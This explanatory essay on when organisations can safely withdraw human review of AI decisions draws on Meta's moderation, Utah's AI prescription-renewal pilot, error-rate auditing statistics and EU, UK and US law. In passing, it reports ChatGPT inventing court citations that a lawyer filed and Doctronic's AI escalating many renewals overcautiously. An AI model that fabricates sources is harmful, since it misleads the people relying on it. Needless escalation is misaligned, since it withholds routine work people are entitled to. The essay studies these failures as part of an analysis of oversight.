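Targets of abuse, like people who were wrongly banned, need a way to reach a person. In *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, considered an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. The account had posted two images with a bullseye over a journalist's face, and Meta reviewed neither promptly. Meta found the threats and banned the account only after the journalist complained to employees she happened to know and they escalated her complaints twice.

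Meta gives accounts strikes for breaking its rules and automatically disables those that collect enough. This account had broken the rules many times and had lost live-broadcasting access ten times, but it was still below the threshold, so it would have stayed up if Meta had relied on the strike count alone. The internal experts considered the threats, their target and the account's history together, and decided that the danger to the journalist was too great to wait for another strike.

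Meta had people who could make the decision but was slow to involve them, so this isn't a case of removed review. A good classifier might have found the bullseyes sooner than the journalist's contacts did. The case still shows what an organisation loses if it keeps the automatic threshold but drops the people allowed to make exceptions to it. The Board upheld the ban and asked Meta to prioritise human review in appeals on borderline cases. It also received more than 750 public comments, many from people who believed that no human had considered their appeals, though the Board didn't investigate those claims in this case.

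Novel risks are the main concern about Meta's product reviews too. Meta's reviewers used to check whether a new feature or algorithm change could expose private data, harm children or spread falsehoods, and it couldn't launch until they approved it. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (May 2025) reported, from internal documents, that Meta would automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire, usually receive an instant decision listing the risks and requirements, and then confirm for itself that it had met the requirements. A person would review the project if it involved new risks or the team wanted advice, but in most cases the team would decide whether to ask for that review.

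A questionnaire works well for risks its writers anticipated, but the answers may not reveal a new kind of risk, and the people best placed to notice one have an incentive to overlook it. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most engineers aren't privacy experts, that Meta doesn't reward them for being cautious, and that some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-ticking. Meta was letting engineers decide whether their own work needed human review, which is like letting whoever wrote a draft in the clinic example decide whether a clinician should see it.

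Meta disputed much of this. It told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted a Meta executive who denied that AI was making any risk decisions at the company. That October, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk team, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026), Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, writes that in most cases AI makes a first pass and experts double-check it. But he also describes the goal as a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback — not the default", which is hard to reconcile with experts checking most cases.

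The design of Meta's new review process is worrying, but its effect on outcomes is unknown. Protti claims "dramatically better outcomes" without giving any figures, and the critics haven't produced any either. It is unclear whether the new process contributed to the bug in the password tool, which Meta launched about ten months after NPR's report, because Meta hasn't disclosed how it reviewed the tool. Human reviewers might also have missed the bug. Meta carries out tens of thousands of these reviews a year, so it could settle much of the argument by giving both the software and its remaining experts a few hundred old proposals with known problems and publishing how many each caught.

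### Failures that a person had signed off

Some of the best-known failures of generative AI happened while a person was formally in charge. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had done the research with ChatGPT, and the other had signed the brief without checking that the cases existed.

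That brief had a reviewer with the training, authority and professional duty to stop it, so it is evidence of how weak human review can be. So are the flawed replies that physicians in the Baltimore study sent to imaginary patients. Counting such cases as harms from automation makes human approval look safer than it is. Catching invented citations doesn't require a second human reader, because software can look up each case in a legal database and stop the filing if one is missing.

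Meta's product teams fall between the two groups. A person confirms that each project meets its requirements, but that person belongs to the team that wants to launch it. This makes someone accountable without adding an independent check. An organisation that records only whether a person approved something would count this as human review, so it should also record whether the approver had a stake in the decision.

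### Where software did as well or better

Meta reports much larger gains for some kinds of content than the 13% average. In early tests, Meta found that its newer systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped about 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Meta chose which results to publish and doesn't define a mistake or give the number of cases, so these figures deserve some scepticism. An improvement is still plausible, because scams come in huge numbers and often follow a pattern.

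One of Meta's examples shows why software might do better even on a single case. Someone logged in to an account from a new place, changed the password and edited the profile. A reviewer who saw any one of these actions would have found it harmless, but the system identified the combination as a takeover. Software has an advantage when all the facts are in the records but too scattered for a reviewer to connect, though people have the advantage when the missing fact is outside the records, as in Rodney's case.

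Removing people also does little damage where few were checking. Meta says its new systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, while its earlier coverage reached about 80 languages. Without automation, users who write in the added languages may have received no decision at all. Similarly, many developers had already switched off their coding agent's permission prompts before Anthropic introduced auto mode. The clinic should ask how carefully its staff read the drafts now, because that determines how much it can lose by ending their review.

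Meta plans to deploy the new systems once they consistently perform better than its current methods, which is a reasonable condition. Whether this condition protects users depends on what Meta measures. For example, a test of single posts wouldn't reveal that a banned user can no longer reach anyone at Meta.

### What gets into the record

Moderation failures make news more often than reductions in mistakes do. Suppose people and software each handle a million cases, and people make 1,000 serious errors while software makes 500. If journalists report one in 500 of the human errors but one in 50 of the software errors, readers will see two stories about people and ten about software, so the safer system will look five times as dangerous.

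Databases of AI incidents can inherit this bias when they draw on news stories, because the number of entries then depends on press attention as well as harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that sorts news stories about AI into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it might. OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026) classed Meta's moderation plan as a hazard because the coverage described no actual harm. The label was sensible given the coverage, but it gives little indication of how many users had already lost accounts by mistake.

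Companies distort the record in the opposite direction, since they choose which of their tests to publish. Meta has released favourable comparisons with its reviewers but not the number of wrongful bans before and after the change. The law requires disclosure of only some kinds of harm. Meta had to tell state officials how many Instagram users the password tool had exposed, so a figure is available. No such notice exists for Tessa's advice, and there might be no public record of it if one advocate hadn't spoken up.

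## Withdrawing review in stages and auditing what is left automated

Complaints and news stories are unreliable, so the clinic has to collect its own evidence on whether it can stop reviewing replies, both while clinicians still read every draft and after they stop reading some of them. A cautious clinic would run the automated check silently alongside its clinicians and compare its decisions with theirs. It would then stop reviewing some replies, starting with the lowest-risk kinds, read a sample of those sent without review, and bring back full review if the sample contained too many errors.

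### Running the check silently

In a silent run, often called shadow mode, the software assesses every draft but blocks none. Clinicians decide as usual without seeing the assessments, because a clinician who knows the software has passed a draft can't give an independent opinion.

If a second clinician reviews only the disagreements, nobody rechecks the errors that both the software and the first clinician passed. At the catch rates assumed earlier, 90% for the software and 35% for clinicians, about six or seven errors a month get past both if their misses are unrelated. Those errors are spread among some 9,700 drafts that both approved, so a random sample of 500 would probably contain none of them. The second clinician should still read such a sample, mixed in with the disagreements, but the clinic needs far more cases before it can call these errors rare.

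### What a clean record supports

Suppose reviewers read n independent cases and find no serious errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Cases with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
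|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The first row is the number of clean deployments that Kang's scheme requires before it moves a coding task to a lower tier. The true error rate may be far below the bound, but a clean run can also be luck. A process that makes a serious error once in 200 cases has a 29% chance of getting through 250 cases without one.

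Requiring zero errors can also fail a system that meets the limit. A system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, has a 78% chance of making at least one error in 3,000 cases. The clinic can allow for a few errors by using a larger sample. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 with one error and 7.8 with three, so three errors in about 7,750 cases still support "below 0.1%". Even with this allowance, the same system would pass only 46% of the time.

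The acceptable error rate should therefore depend on the harm an error could cause. For replies about opening hours, 1% may be good enough, and 300 cases without an error would support it. For replies that could injure someone, the clinic might want 0.01%, which would require 30,000 such cases, or three months of its entire volume. A type of message that arrives 50 times a month would take five years to reach even the 3,000 cases needed to support 0.1%, so clinicians should probably keep reading it.

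The cases also have to be independent. Three hundred patients asking the same question about Easter Monday provide little more evidence than one, because the software will probably handle them all the same way.

### Correcting for errors that reviewers miss

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only a share c, a clean record only bounds p × c, and the upper bound on p becomes 3/(c × n). The physicians in the Baltimore study caught about a third of the planted errors. At that rate, 250 clean cases support only the claim that p is below 3.6%, and it would take 9,000 clean cases to support the claim that p is below 0.1%.

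The clinic can estimate c by seeding known errors. If it seeds 60 and clinicians stop 45, the estimate of c is 75%, and the bound from 250 clean cases is 1.6%. With only 60 seeded errors, c could be as low as 64%, which would raise the bound to 1.9%. The clinic can correct its count of real errors in the same way. If clinicians find 6 in a month, the best estimate of the true number is 8.

The seeded errors have to resemble real ones. Reviewers who catch 90% of misspelled drug names may catch only 25% of missed warning signs, so the clinic should measure each kind separately and seed past mistakes where it has them. It can't seed a mistake that nobody recognises, and the corrected bound is still too optimistic for those errors.

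### The terms of Utah's pilot

Utah is testing the staged withdrawal of human review with real patients. In January 2026 the state let an AI system from the company Doctronic begin renewing prescriptions. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software looks up their prescriptions in Surescripts, which holds pharmacy dispensing records. The patient then answers the AI's questions about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness. The AI either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a drug or change a treatment.

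The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before a renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
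| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a stricter first phase, in which physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The agreement sets the total at 250 patients across all classes, and *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in a medical journal, gives the same figure. The difference is large because the drug list has at least nine classes. If reviewers found no errors, 250 cases in each class would let the state put the error rate below 1.2% for every class, while 250 cases spread evenly over nine classes would only let it put each rate below about 10%.

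According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list of about 190 drugs excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. It includes ibuprofen and naproxen, so press reports that it excludes pain drugs are too broad. The list also includes both vitamin D and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and the three phases apply to all the drugs in the same way. A clinic that withdrew review from low-risk classes first would stop reviewing vitamin D prescriptions long before those for apixaban.

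The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking for immediate suspension, and the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgment about dose, side effects and whether the drug still works. State officials refused, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician still reviewed every renewal and that the AI would have to show consistent safety before each new phase.

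The reply is a good answer for Phase 1 but weaker for the later phases. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks, so it is hard to tell in advance which results would keep the pilot in Phase 1.

In May the office proposed separate rules for the riskiest drugs. Flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, would come off the list. Patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would answer questions about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures before each refill, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. These patients would also have to see a physician around day 90. These proposals fit the risks much better than a count of patients does.

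### What the first results support

In its first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewing prescriptions in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the remaining 9%, they wanted more information, such as new lab results, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

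The 97% agreement rate is biased upward because second physicians saw only the cases in which the first had doubted the AI. Their reviews could raise the rate but not lower it. A fairer test would also have second physicians review a sample of the renewals that the first had approved.

The physicians also based their judgments on the information the AI had gathered. According to the office's memo, a dispensing record may lack information such as kidney tests, new diagnoses and a note that another doctor has stopped the drug. Without that information, the AI and the physician can agree on a renewal that is wrong. The office recommended encouraging, but not requiring, patients to share their full records, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. For patients who do share them, a physician could decide again with the full record to measure how often the missing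 information changes the decision.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy listed no serious safety incidents on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, and described the disagreements it had received as "minor-to-moderate risk" or lower. This is reassuring about the AI and the physicians together, but it is weaker evidence about the AI alone because a physician had to authorise every renewal.

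The published percentages don't include the number of cases, so outsiders can't calculate a proper upper bound on the rate of serious errors. If Phase 1 ended with 250 patients, one request each and no serious errors found, the AI would have approved about 180 of the requests. That would support a rate below 1.7% if reviewers catch every error, or below 2.2% if they catch 75%. If ten of those approvals were for blood thinners, the bound for blood thinners alone would be 26%. If Phase 2 also turned up no serious errors, the total would reach about 900 approvals and the overall bound would fall to 0.33%, again assuming reviewers catch every error. Doctronic says many patients come back for second and third prescriptions, but these add less evidence than new patients would.

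The pilot may also run out of time. It was still in Phase 1 after seven months. If that was because fewer than 250 patients had used it, the next 1,000 would take more than two years at the same pace. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more.

Utah has also approved a second AI system for refills, from August AI. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes the same move from review before release to review afterwards. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the expanded programme will have third-party evaluators. That would be an improvement on the first pilot, whose early results came from Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since begun an independent review of those results.

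### Sampling what nobody reads

In Phase 3, Utah's physicians would review 5–10% of renewals. A fixed percentage gives weak evidence when volume is low. Five percent of 200 renewals is ten cases, and if all ten are free of errors, reviewers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 26%. Five percent of 20,000 is 1,000 cases, and if all of those are free of errors, they can conclude that the rate is below 0.3%. It is better to decide how low an error rate the audit must be able to confirm, then calculate how many cases that requires.

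The auditor must also choose between a random sample and one weighted towards risk. Suppose the clinic now releases 9,000 replies a month unread. The 8,000 routine replies contain 8 serious errors, and the 1,000 that tell patients how to prepare for a test contain 20. Clinicians have time to read 900 of the replies, and we assume for simplicity that they notice every error in those they read.

| Sample | Routine replies read | Test instructions read | Errors found on average |
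|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 800 | 100 | 2.8 |
| Weighted towards risk | 400 | 500 | 10.4 |

The weighted sample finds nearly four times as many errors for the same work, which gives the clinic more chances to fix faults. But its raw error rate, 10.4 in 900 replies or 1.2%, overstates the true rate of 0.31%. To recover the true rate, the clinic multiplies each error by the number of replies that each reviewed reply represents, which is 2 for test instructions and 20 for routine replies. This gives 10 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 28 errors in 9,000 replies.

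This works only if clinicians read a random sample of each kind of reply. If they read no routine replies, they learn nothing about the 8 errors among them. The estimate for routine replies is also rough, because each error found in the sample counts as 20.

### When full review comes back

Before seeing any results, the clinic should set the error limit that will restore review, because a bad month will be tempting to explain away. Suppose the clinic accepts an error rate of 0.1% and reads 1,000 randomly chosen replies a month. The table gives the chance that each limit restores review, assuming clinicians notice every error.

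| Errors that restore review | If the true rate is still 0.1% | If it has risen to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 26% | 96% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 88% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 74% |

Three seems a reasonable limit. It would bring review back unnecessarily about once a year and detect a fivefold rise within a month 88% of the time. An error that kills or nearly kills someone should restore review at once, whatever the count. Utah's agreement with Doctronic has no such numerical limit, but either party can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

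Restoring review also takes staff time. Reviewing 9,000 replies a month at one minute each takes 150 hours, and a clinic that has given those hours to other work can't get them back overnight. It could instead stop sending drafted replies of the affected kind and let those patients wait longer for a clinician. Either way, the clinic needs to plan its response in advance. Claude Code's auto mode similarly has a rule for handing control back to the user after repeated blocks.

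### Changes that reset the evidence

A system's clean record applies only to the version that was reviewed, because a new model, prompt, policy, drug list or data source can introduce errors that the old version never made. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* cites a related concern from Michelle Mello of Stanford that vendors will make large changes after approval with less scrutiny than the original system received.

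Doctronic's results contain a likely example. Physicians considered 31% of the AI's escalations overly cautious, and a co-founder says the company can tune the system to approve more. The overly cautious escalations are about 9% of all requests. If the AI started approving every request like them, its approval rate would rise from 72% to about 81%. Roughly one approval in nine would then be of a kind it had never approved before, and the earlier record would contain very little information about those patients.

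After a change to the system, the clinic can run the new version on saved messages and compare its decisions with the old ones. If 30 of 1,000 decisions differ, clinicians can concentrate on those 30. This comparison works less well for a system that questions patients, because the new version may ask something that the saved conversation doesn't answer.

A release gate makes this kind of test compulsory. Maiorano built one for the marketing chatbot whose answers were used in the comparison of judges and people. The gate scored each new version on five measures, using a bank of test questions that grew from 59 to 133.

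| Measure | Needed for release |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a fault | At least 80% |
| Context kept over a long conversation | At least 90% |
| Response time for 95% of answers | Under 15 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% |
| Sources cited where required | At least 80% |

The gate released versions that met all five targets, sent back any that fell below 70% of a target, such as 56% for citing sources, and held the rest for an engineer. In 38 runs it rejected two versions, both of which it would have released without the test for sources. This was a small trial on one company's internal system, but it shows how a serious fault can appear in one measure while the others look normal.

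A clinic would need stricter limits than Maiorano's, which allow a version to fail 5% of its safety tests. One of those failures could be advice to double a dose of blood thinner. Any failure on a short list of dangerous cases should block the release. The gate should also compare each version with the last one. Before the study, the chatbot completed about 92–95% of tasks, so its failures could have doubled without breaching the 80% limit. Passing the gate also doesn't establish a real-world error rate. The 3/n rule doesn't apply because the engineers chose the questions and reused them.

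### Whether the control ran

Auditors distinguish between a written control, a control that operates, and evidence that it operated. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, applies this distinction to human review of AI. In Utah, the written control is the clause requiring physician review for the first 250 patients. An operating control would be software that can't send a renewal to the pharmacy until a physician has approved it. The evidence would be a record of who approved each renewal and when.

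An organisation can have an approval policy, a control that enforces it, or a record of approvals without having the others. A policy may require approval while staff share a password that approves everything. A control may work perfectly but leave no record, so nobody can later prove that it was on. A log of approvals may show only that somebody clicked a button, not that they reviewed the output.

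An auditor can test all three by taking 30 renewals from the pharmacies' records and asking Doctronic for the matching reviews. Starting with the pharmacies is important because a renewal that bypassed review might also be missing from the company's log.

For each case, the log needs the request, the records the software retrieved, the output, the result of every check, and the versions of the model, prompt and policy. If a person reviewed the case, the log also needs what they saw, how long they took, and what they changed or rejected and why. For an audit sample, it must include each case's probability of selection so that the weights can be calculated. Seeded cases need a label that reviewers can't see. The log contains a lot of private data, so the clinic has to restrict access to it and decide when to delete it.

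Software exists for much of this, but there is little evidence that it works. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of tools such as audit logs, release gates and monitors. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, and fewer tested them in realistic conditions. The tools rarely connected a warning from a running system to both the version that caused it and the person responsible for acting on it.

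### What an audit comes too late to change

If an audit finds that the AI renewed a drug for someone with new kidney disease, good logs let the clinic find every similar renewal and call those patients. Whether the audit helps the first patient depends on how soon it happens. In Phase 2, Utah's physicians review renewals after the pharmacy has received them. The pharmacist can often cancel the order before the patient collects it if the review happens within the hour, but after a week the patient may have taken a week of tablets. State officials say the review must come soon after the prescription, but the agreement's description of Phase 2 sets no deadline.

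Some actions leave no time to catch a mistake before it does harm. Once the clinic has emailed a girl's test results to her school or deleted the only copy of a record, an audit a minute later can only document the damage.

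## What the law requires a person to do

An organisation may have to keep human review even when its software has a low error rate. Some laws require a person to take part in a decision however accurate the software is, and others let the people affected ask for a person to reconsider it. Utah had to relax its own rules to let software renew prescriptions in a pilot. The table lists the main duties covered here.

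| Law | What a person must do | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Be able to monitor, override and stop a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Take a significant decision, or reconsider an automated one on request | May 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Reconsider a significant automated decision on request | February 2026 |
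| California health insurance law | Decide whether to deny care as medically unnecessary | January 2025 |
| Arizona health insurance law | Review each such denial using independent medical judgment | July 2026 |
| California employment law | Take part in a decision to fire someone | Signed 30 September 2026 |

None of these laws specifies what share of errors the human reviewer must catch. An organisation could therefore comply with a fairly weak human check, but break the law if it used an excellent automated check instead.

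### Overseeing a high-risk system

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. The clinic's message sorter might qualify as high-risk if the clinic were in the EU, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes triage of emergency patients. The tool that drafts replies might fall outside these rules unless it counts as a medical device that needs outside certification.

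The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text on human oversight as amended to July 2026, requires the provider to supply the system in a form that lets its overseers do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| What overseers must be able to do | Example for the message sorter |
|---|---|
| Understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Notice that it misses emergencies described in Tamil |
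| Remain aware of automation bias | Know that staff tend to accept the risk level it chose |
| Interpret its output correctly | Know that "low risk" describes the message and not the patient |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output, or not use it | Send a "low risk" message to a nurse |
| Intervene, or stop it safely | Switch it off so that every message goes to staff |

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, so human-on-the-loop control can comply. A nurse who monitors the sorter, corrects it and can switch it off may be enough. Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a system acting alone on dangerous cases needs more than a stop button.

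The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement doesn't apply to police, border or asylum uses where it is disproportionate under the law. The second check may add less protection than it seems to, because two people comparing the same similar faces will probably make some of the same mistakes.

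The provider only has to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, and people who are aware of a bias can still fail to resist it. Wrong advice appears to have misled many of the physicians in the Pakistani trial despite their training.

The 2025 legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and that the awareness duty will be hard to enforce. For example, a software company can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital using the software decides how many drafts a clinician has to read in an hour.

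The deployer also has duties, although they don't fully solve this problem. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior receptionist who isn't allowed to overrule the sorter wouldn't qualify. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, but the article sets no minimum. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend it if there is reason to think that normal use creates a serious enough risk. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The clinic might want to keep them longer, because a patient may take more than six months to discover the harm from a missed warning sign.

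The amending regulation, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties. According to a table from the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, the deadline for the listed uses, which include credit scoring and screening job applicants, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The deadline for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

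Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how providers can comply. These standards may settle questions that Article 14 leaves open, such as what evidence shows that an overseer can detect faults. For now, organisations can consult guidance such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. That guideline refers to the June 2024 version of the Act. Providers and deployers must already support their staff's AI literacy, a duty that isn't limited to high-risk systems.

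### When a score counts as a decision

The delay doesn't affect the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at Université Grenoble Alpes, suggests in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that organisations planning human oversight look to the GDPR for guidance.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a loan is a typical example. Refusing to renew a patient's prescription could well be another, but telling the patient the clinic's opening hours is not.

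An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. For these decisions, the law allows fully automated control at the commit point but requires human intervention afterwards if the person objects.

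Health data get more protection. A clinic generally can't base a solely automated decision on them unless the patient has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. A contract isn't enough. The clinic would therefore need to establish a legal basis before letting software refuse prescriptions, even if tests showed that the software made fewer mistakes than the clinic's doctors.

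An obvious way around Article 22 is to have an employee approve whatever the software recommends and then claim the decision wasn't solely automated. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for details about her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

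The Court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, there would have been a gap in the applicant's protection, because SCHUFA could say it hadn't made a decision and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

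SCHUFA produced its score with statistics, not generative AI, but the court's reasoning could extend to a language model that rates applications. Suppose a company sells hospitals a model that ranks referrals by urgency, and staff nearly always follow the ranking. A court might find that the ranking itself counts as the decision about who waits, even though a hospital employee confirms each place in the queue. The outcome would depend largely on how significantly the wait affected the patient and how heavily staff relied on the ranking.

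Article 22 may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed clarifying that an organisation can automate a decision under the contract exception even when a person could have made it. In March 2026 *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights group EDRi, reported that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the plan to weaken the article. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*). Talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members agree their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing article applies in the meantime.

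### What makes involvement meaningful

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 addresses nominal review by treating a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using automated processing to evaluate a person's characteristics, such as their health or reliability. The government can make regulations specifying that certain kinds of involvement do or don't count as meaningful.

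The Act is also looser than the GDPR in that it allows most significant decisions to be fully automated if the organisation tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data, so a British clinic has less freedom to automate decisions than a British lender.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, says in its AI guidance that reviewers need the authority and competence to go against the software's recommendation. They should weigh the recommendation rather than routinely apply it, and consider all the available input data and other relevant factors.

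A clinician who sees only a draft and an "approve" button would probably fail this test, because they can't see the patient's chart, which is part of the input. A clinician whose manager treats every override as a delay they must explain would probably fail too. A clinician with the chart, enough time and real discretion would have a good chance of passing, even if they approved nearly every draft.

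Testing reviewers with planted errors would give better evidence of meaningful involvement than the approval rate. If a bank's reviewers reverse almost none of the automated refusals that contain a planted error, the software is effectively making the decisions, whatever the bank's policy is. The UK Act doesn't require this test, but a regulator should find the result more persuasive than a log of clicks.

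### Denials of care and dismissals

Some American states reserve particular decisions for a qualified person. California's Senate Bill 1120 covers health insurers that use software when reviewing whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on the grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

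Arizona's House Bill 2175 requires an insurer's medical director to personally review a denial based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. This seems to rule out adopting a colleague's or a model's view without independent review. The rule fits the finding that wrong advice can mislead physicians whether they believe it came from a person or a model.

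Both laws focus on decisions against the patient. An insurer can let software approve a scan without a doctor, but can't let it refuse one without a doctor. This division is sensible if a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money while a wrong refusal can leave a disease untreated. It also means doctors need to read only the cases the software won't approve.

Doctors may do very little review even when they are required to make the decision. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said that the process sped up payments for common, low-cost tests and took place after treatment, so it didn't deny anyone care. Cigna's software only matched tests with diagnoses and wasn't generative AI.

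California's law is better than a rule that requires only a signature, because it lists what the clinician must consider, and nobody could consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. It is also harder to enforce, because an inspector would need to know which records the clinician opened and for how long, as well as who signed the denial.

On 30 September 2026, California's governor also signed a ban on firing decisions made only by AI, a year after vetoing an earlier bill on automated decisions at work. The ban takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the bill sets another date. As with the GDPR, much depends on how "only" is interpreted. For example, software might flag a warehouse worker for low output, and a manager might dismiss her after reading a generated summary. A careful manager would first check whether the scanner had been broken or she had been on medical leave. If the manager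 checks nothing, the software has supplied all the grounds for the dismissal, even though a person signed it.

### Accountability for the whole process

Executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider human approval of single outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, an article on the news site Risk.net. The executives want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the entire process, as firms did before they had generative AI.

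For example, a bank might use a model to summarise 50,000 customer complaints a month. Under output review, an employee approves each summary, whereas process accountability makes an executive responsible for the results and for how the model is chosen, how it is tested before launch, how summaries are sampled and how the bank responds when complaints go missing. The executive could have employees read some summaries, but would still be responsible if they approved them.

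British banks already have a legal structure for process accountability. Under the Senior Managers Regime, banks assign areas of responsibility to named executives, and regulators can penalise an executive who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. Process accountability also fits what is known about errors better than output review does. Someone who receives monthly test results can see that the model leaves out fraud complaints more often than other complaints, which an employee can't tell from reading one summary.

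The regulators' remarks are about how banks manage risk, and they don't remove a customer's rights under data protection law. An executive can be accountable for a lending model without reconsidering any particular loan. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. A bank that follows financial law on internal governance is treated as having met the duty to monitor a high-risk system, but it must still assign oversight to competent people.

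Process accountability can also become a formality. An executive may sign an annual statement about a model they don't understand, just as a clerk may approve a summary they haven't read. Process accountability works better only if the executive has evidence about errors and the power to stop the system.

### What accuracy does not supply

People who defend a legal right to human involvement argue that someone affected by a serious decision is owed a responsible decision-maker, reasons and a chance to contest the result. This argument doesn't depend on people making fewer mistakes than software. Suppose software wrongly refuses 1% of creditworthy applicants and bank staff wrongly refuse 3%. An applicant whose income the software misread still needs someone who can look at her payslips and change the decision.

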